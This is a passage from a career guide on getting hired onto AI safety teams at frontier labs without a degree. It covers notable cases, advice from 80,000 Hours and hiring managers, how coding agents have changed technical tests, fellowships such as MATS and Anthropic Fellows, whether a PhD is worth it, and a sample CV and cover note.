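A less famous case is closer to an ordinary applicant's situation. An OpenAI researcher with no undergraduate degree has described getting into machine learning alone, publishing papers without much mentorship, and then joining the company. The researcher called the case "quite unusual" and warned others against generalizing from it. The papers gave OpenAI evidence of research ability before it hired the researcher.

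Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, which might have taken six years, and got a job at OpenAI after spending six weeks preparing for the interview. His case shows only that he didn't need a PhD. He already had the right background for the work and the strong academic record that admission to Stanford's program requires. Catherine Olsson took a similar path, starting a PhD at New York University on computational models of human vision before working at OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic.

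Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge and, like Ziegler and Olsson, would meet any lab's bachelor's requirement. Only Olah's career supports the claim that "you don't need a degree", though people sometimes cite Nanda alongside him as proof of it.

None of these well-known cases involves someone without a degree joining a frontier lab's safety team since 2024. There may be such hires who aren't publicly known, because few employees write publicly about their education and someone without a degree may prefer not to mention it. But the public stories mostly come from a time when the field was smaller and the labs received fewer applications.

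### Why there is no hiring rate

The labs don't publish how many people without degrees apply for safety jobs, so outsiders can't work out the success rate from examples of people who were hired. Five hires would be a remarkably good rate of one in ten if 50 such people had applied, but only one in a thousand if 5,000 had.

Staff counts and lists of inspiring careers leave out people who tried to enter the field and failed, as well as those who saw "bachelor's degree" in a posting and didn't apply. In a comment on Jones's article, for example, a self-taught web programmer described four frustrating years of trying to find a way into machine learning or AI safety.

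The success rate of applicants without degrees would need to be compared with that of graduates, who also get rejected. A one-in-a-thousand chance would suggest little disadvantage if graduates had a one-in-900 chance. The two groups may also differ in ability. If only exceptionally good programmers apply without a degree, they could succeed as often as graduates even though recruiters hold the missing degree against them. A fair test would compare applicants with similar work and experience, separately for engineers and scientists.

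Anthropic may already have much of the data for this. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's study of its own workforce used the scorecards that interviewers fill in when they make hiring decisions. Someone would have to match those scorecards to applicants' education, probably by going through CVs.

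## What do 80,000 Hours and hiring managers advise?

80,000 Hours and hiring managers mostly advise people to produce work that a lab can check and put it where a recruiter will see it first. They say much more about applying without a PhD than about applying without any degree. Some of their best-known tests date from before AI could write most of the code, so applicants need to compare them with how the labs interviewed in 2026.

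### The 80,000 Hours career review

The fullest guide is *AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact work. Much of the advice is older than the August 2026 copy, which still used salary data from 2020 and described one organisation's hiring as of 2023.

80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, but most jobs don't need one. The review is slightly inconsistent about how many technical research roles require a PhD, giving "many (but definitely not all)" in one passage and only "some" in another. It says a strong software engineer could apply for contributor roles right away, even without a machine learning background, and some contributors later become leads.

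80,000 Hours generally recommends a quantitative degree, such as maths, computer science or engineering, because most of these cover the calculus, linear algebra and statistics behind machine learning. It lists online courses and textbooks for people without one, but warns that many people find it fairly tough to learn alone, with much less structure and mentorship.

80,000 Hours gives the same reading list to everyone without a quantitative degree, whether they are history graduates or left school at 18. It doesn't discuss how much experience would make up for a missing bachelor's degree, or whether a working programmer should go back to university. The closest it comes is a link to its podcast interview with Chris Olah about working at top labs without an undergraduate degree. One of the routes it suggests, a DeepMind internship, is for students with at least two years of technical study.

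### Two tests of readiness

80,000 Hours repeats two tests that lab staff have suggested for engineers. For one, DeepMind's safety team wrote that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Reproducing a paper means writing the code from the published description, training the model and getting results close to the paper's. Three hundred hours is seven and a half weeks of full-time work, or 30 weeks at ten hours a week alongside a job.

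Trying this doesn't require a degree. 80,000 Hours advises people to post their code or a blog about their progress online, and to get feedback on their choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it.

A good public write-up can help an applicant a lot. Rohin Shah, who now leads DeepMind's AGI safety team, read a blog post by Matthew Rahtz while choosing interns for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Shah thought the post was easily enough for an interview and most of what was needed for an offer. 80,000 Hours also recommends a post by Rahtz, on reproducing a reinforcement learning paper, which is probably the same one. But Shah picked this example because it was so good, so it doesn't show how often recruiters notice ordinary blog posts.

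The second test is whether an engineer could add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Andy Jones described this test in 2021, and 80,000 Hours attributes it to a hiring manager at Anthropic. Jones reasoned that an engineer who could do this for PyTorch, a widely used library, could probably do it for Anthropic's own code. In one passage, 80,000 Hours makes the test slightly harder by requiring a "complex" feature or a "very serious" bug.

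80,000 Hours leaves out the other half of Jones's test, which was to give a nuanced, well-thought-out answer to a question about AI and the future. One reader objected that this favoured people who speak well, and that candidates would now rehearse their answers. Jones replied that the test was only for engineers to apply to themselves.

Some readers found the article discouraging. The frustrated self-taught web programmer felt that people in the field were calling AI an emergency while also saying that only a top programmer living in the right place could help. Another reader, an average software engineer with more than five years' experience, asked how to get from there to the level Jones wanted. Jones had planned a second article on that question but found the subject much harder than expected.

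Training was also scarce. Redwood Research had recently received about 500 applications for 30 places on a machine learning course. Anthropic could therefore be short of great engineers even though hundreds of people wanted to train as engineers.

### Does a code contribution still prove as much?

In 2021, contributing a difficult feature to a major library was good evidence that someone could program. It probably no longer is, because coding agents, AI systems that write and test code with little help, can now do much of that work.

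Anthropic had this problem with one of its hiring tests. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes a take-home test for performance engineers, who make models run faster. Candidates had four hours, later reduced to two, to speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people completed it, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

By May 2025, over half the candidates would have done better by giving Claude the whole task. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score a human had achieved in two hours. Hume replaced the test with unusual programming puzzles that Opus 4.5 failed, though newer models may be able to solve them.

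The old test had been especially useful for candidates with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and Anthropic was confident enough to hire them because of their scores. They presumably had degrees, but such a test should help people without degrees in the same way. If AI makes these tests useless, employers may rely more on CVs, which would hurt applicants without degrees.

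Hume also released the original test as an open challenge with no time limit. Anyone who gets the program below 1,487 clock cycles, Opus 4.5's best result at its launch, can email Anthropic their code and a resume. But Claude had already reached 1,363 cycles with a better set-up, so an entry just under the threshold may show only that the applicant gave Claude plenty of time. The job isn't a safety role, but the challenge is a rare way to get a lab's attention through work alone.

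Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that all of the DeepMind safety team's engineering interviews allow coding agents, and that they expect most people who choose not to use them to fail. They mostly care how productive someone will be with strong agents. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) sets nearly the opposite rules, banning AI in live interviews and take-home tests unless Anthropic explicitly allows it. Someone applying to both labs needs to practise working with and without AI.

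A code contribution is still worth making, but much of its value now comes from the discussion around it. If a library's maintainers questioned the design and the contributor defended or improved it, a recruiter can read that exchange. A write-up of a reproduced paper is more convincing if it explains a failed run and how the author found the cause, because an interviewer can ask about it. The "few hundred hours" in DeepMind's old test is probably too long for someone working with agents.

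Practising timed coding puzzles looks less worthwhile. Farquhar and Shah say their screening interview won't include the standard ones. MATS, a fellowship that pairs people with experienced safety researchers, found that coding-test scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of fellows during the program (MATS, 2026). This may be partly because only successful applicants get ratings, and most of them can code well.

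### What hiring managers want to see

Anthropic advises applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their resume. This is especially useful to people without a degree, because the reader sees their work before the education section. Anthropic also tells engineers to apply as engineers, since they will do better in the interviews and have just as much influence once hired. It gives no feedback on resumes or interviews, but people can reapply after 12 months, or sooner if their experience has changed significantly.

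DeepMind's safety team strongly encourages applicants to include an optional note, which it reads together with their CV. Farquhar and Shah ask for one paragraph on why the applicant would be a good fit and one on why they want the job, in "simple blunt language". They find it hard to tell from a CV whether someone takes the risks from AGI seriously, so people who haven't worked on these risks need to explain why they want to start. Anthropic tests something similar in a "culture interview" about values and ethical dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*.

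DeepMind's needs have moved towards engineering. In December 2025 Shah told 80,000 Hours podcast host Robert Wiblin that the team usually knew which safety measures it wanted, but had difficulty adding them to Gemini without breaking something else. It therefore needed more people who would do the obvious thing and get it finished, and relatively fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. That should help experienced programmers without research degrees, although DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time.

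Smaller employers want people who need little supervision. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, interviewed more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* (2026). The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could own and lead work independently. Candidates could show this ability through years of professional experience or "a few impressive projects". The managers didn't expect years of work in AI safety.

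These organisations had fewer than 50 staff and less time to train people than a frontier lab, so their standard may not apply at Anthropic or DeepMind. BlueDot also reports that employers see its free 30-hour course as a strong sign of motivation. BlueDot has an obvious interest in that claim, and the course wouldn't replace a degree.

Neel Nanda advises doing a lot of work in public. In 2025 he told Wiblin that his success was mostly luck, but that people can increase their "luck surface area" by creating more chances for something good to happen. He once wrote a blog post every day for a month, and those posts helped start the field of mechanistic interpretability. He also posts unedited three-hour videos of himself reading papers, and one video had 30,000 views.

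Nanda thinks beginners should use language models actively when learning. Instead of asking for a summary of a paper, they can summarise it themselves and ask for criticism, or ask for exercises that test their understanding. This might make up for some of the structure that self-taught people lack. However, Nanda had a Cambridge mathematics degree as well as his public work, and interviews like his don't include people whose blogs found no readers.

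### Fellowships as a source of experience

A fellowship can give self-taught applicants a research project, a mentor and a reference, which they usually lack. The reference may matter most. In its selection analysis, MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind of reference.

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 12 weeks |
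| Stipend | $3,850 a week | $6,400 a month |
| Degree requirement | None | None stated |
| What fellows did next | Over 35% joined Anthropic | About 80% work in AI safety or security |
| Job results by education | None published | None published |

Anthropic tells prospective fellows that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. The fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals, and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic to work full time on safety.

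This is a very high rate for a company that rejects most applicants. But Anthropic had already chosen the fellows through references, technical tests and interviews, so some of them could have got a job there anyway. Anthropic also doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who need their own right to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS is open to anyone who will be 18 by the start date and welcomes all backgrounds and levels of experience. Its call for the winter 2027 program said it looks for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook". About 2,210 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, or about 18 for each place.

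The 80% figure comes from MATS (2026) and covers alumni who finished before 2025. It includes work at non-profits and start-ups, so it isn't the share that frontier labs hired. A 2025 alumni survey asked about frontier labs, but the results MATS gives are hard to believe. In one group, all 18 people supposedly worked at one. The survey also included only alumni who chose to answer.

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that about 2% of applicants in each of four cohorts before summer 2026 had no college education, or roughly 100 people out of 4,812. MATS doesn't report how many of them got a place. The figure for summer 2026 is 0%, but the education levels for that cohort add up to only 75%, so some of the data must be missing.

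A 2024 survey by MATS suggests that few of its alumni lacked a degree. Among the 72 who answered, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%.

Education level may not predict much about how well fellows do once they arrive. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested it along with coding scores, technical knowledge and, in later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, and no single factor was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. But each cohort in the analysis had fewer than 70 fellows. Nearly all of them were probably graduates, so the result mainly compares bachelor's degrees with higher ones.

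### The case for and against a PhD

80,000 Hours sees the main benefit of a PhD as practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda. Nanda, who has no PhD, agrees that PhD students often have more freedom to try new ideas than employees do. He thinks the field still needs people who can come up with new agendas.

The main drawback of a PhD is the time it takes, usually four to six years. Many students also find the work isolating, and a famous supervisor may be too busy to teach them much. Nanda thinks people wrongly assume they have to finish. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, and would leave as soon as a serious organisation offered a research job that looked better. He persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early to join his team, and admits he is biased about whether that was right.

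80,000 Hours argues that a PhD can still be worthwhile despite rapid progress in AI, because a student can do useful research during it and because finding work that suits you probably matters more than starting a few years sooner. This argument is reasonable for someone who could start a PhD now, but much weaker for someone without a bachelor's degree, who would normally need three or four years to get one first, making seven to ten years in total.

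Admission to a PhD program is another obstacle. 80,000 Hours estimates that a top-20 machine learning program would expect something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. A self-taught programmer with those papers would already have good evidence to show a lab without doing the PhD.

For a working programmer with no degree, an engineering job or a fellowship looks like a better next step than a PhD. A student halfway through a bachelor's, however, has good reason to finish, since it takes only a year or two and removes both the doubt about the equivalence clause and a serious visa problem.

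### A worked example

This illustration uses a fictional programmer who left university after a year and is applying to be a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team. The CV might read:

> **Selected work**
> - Reproduced a paper on detecting lies in language models (code and write-up linked). Two of the three main results held up. The third came from test data leaking into the training set, which the authors confirmed.
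> - Fixed a memory bug in a major machine learning library (discussion with maintainers linked).
>
> **Experience**
> - 2021–2026: Senior software engineer, medical imaging company. Built the system that four research scientists use to test models. Cut a full test run from nine hours to 50 minutes.
> - 2017–2021: Software engineer, payments company.
>
> **Education**
> - 2016–2017: First year of a computer science degree. Left to take a job.

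And the note:

> I've spent five years working with a team of scientists, building the tools researchers use to run experiments, and I'm good at finding out why a result is wrong. When I reproduced the lie-detection paper, a coding agent wrote most of the code but missed the data leak, which I found because the third result looked too good. I want to work on this because I think AI could soon be more capable than the people checking it, and we don't have a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving us. I've spent my evenings on that problem since last year and would like to work on it full time. I'm happy to do the dull parts of getting a safety measure into a real product.

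The CV covers each of DeepMind's minimum requirements. The nine years of work count as the "equivalent practical experience", with some margin in case DeepMind won't count the same years towards both the degree and the three years of relevant work. The work with the four scientists shows experience with research teams. The education section is honest and short, and the note includes no apology for it.

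Many self-taught programmers couldn't match the experience of working with scientists. Someone who has only worked on ordinary products would not meet that requirement, however good their code. A fellowship or a volunteer project with a research group would probably help them more than another online course.
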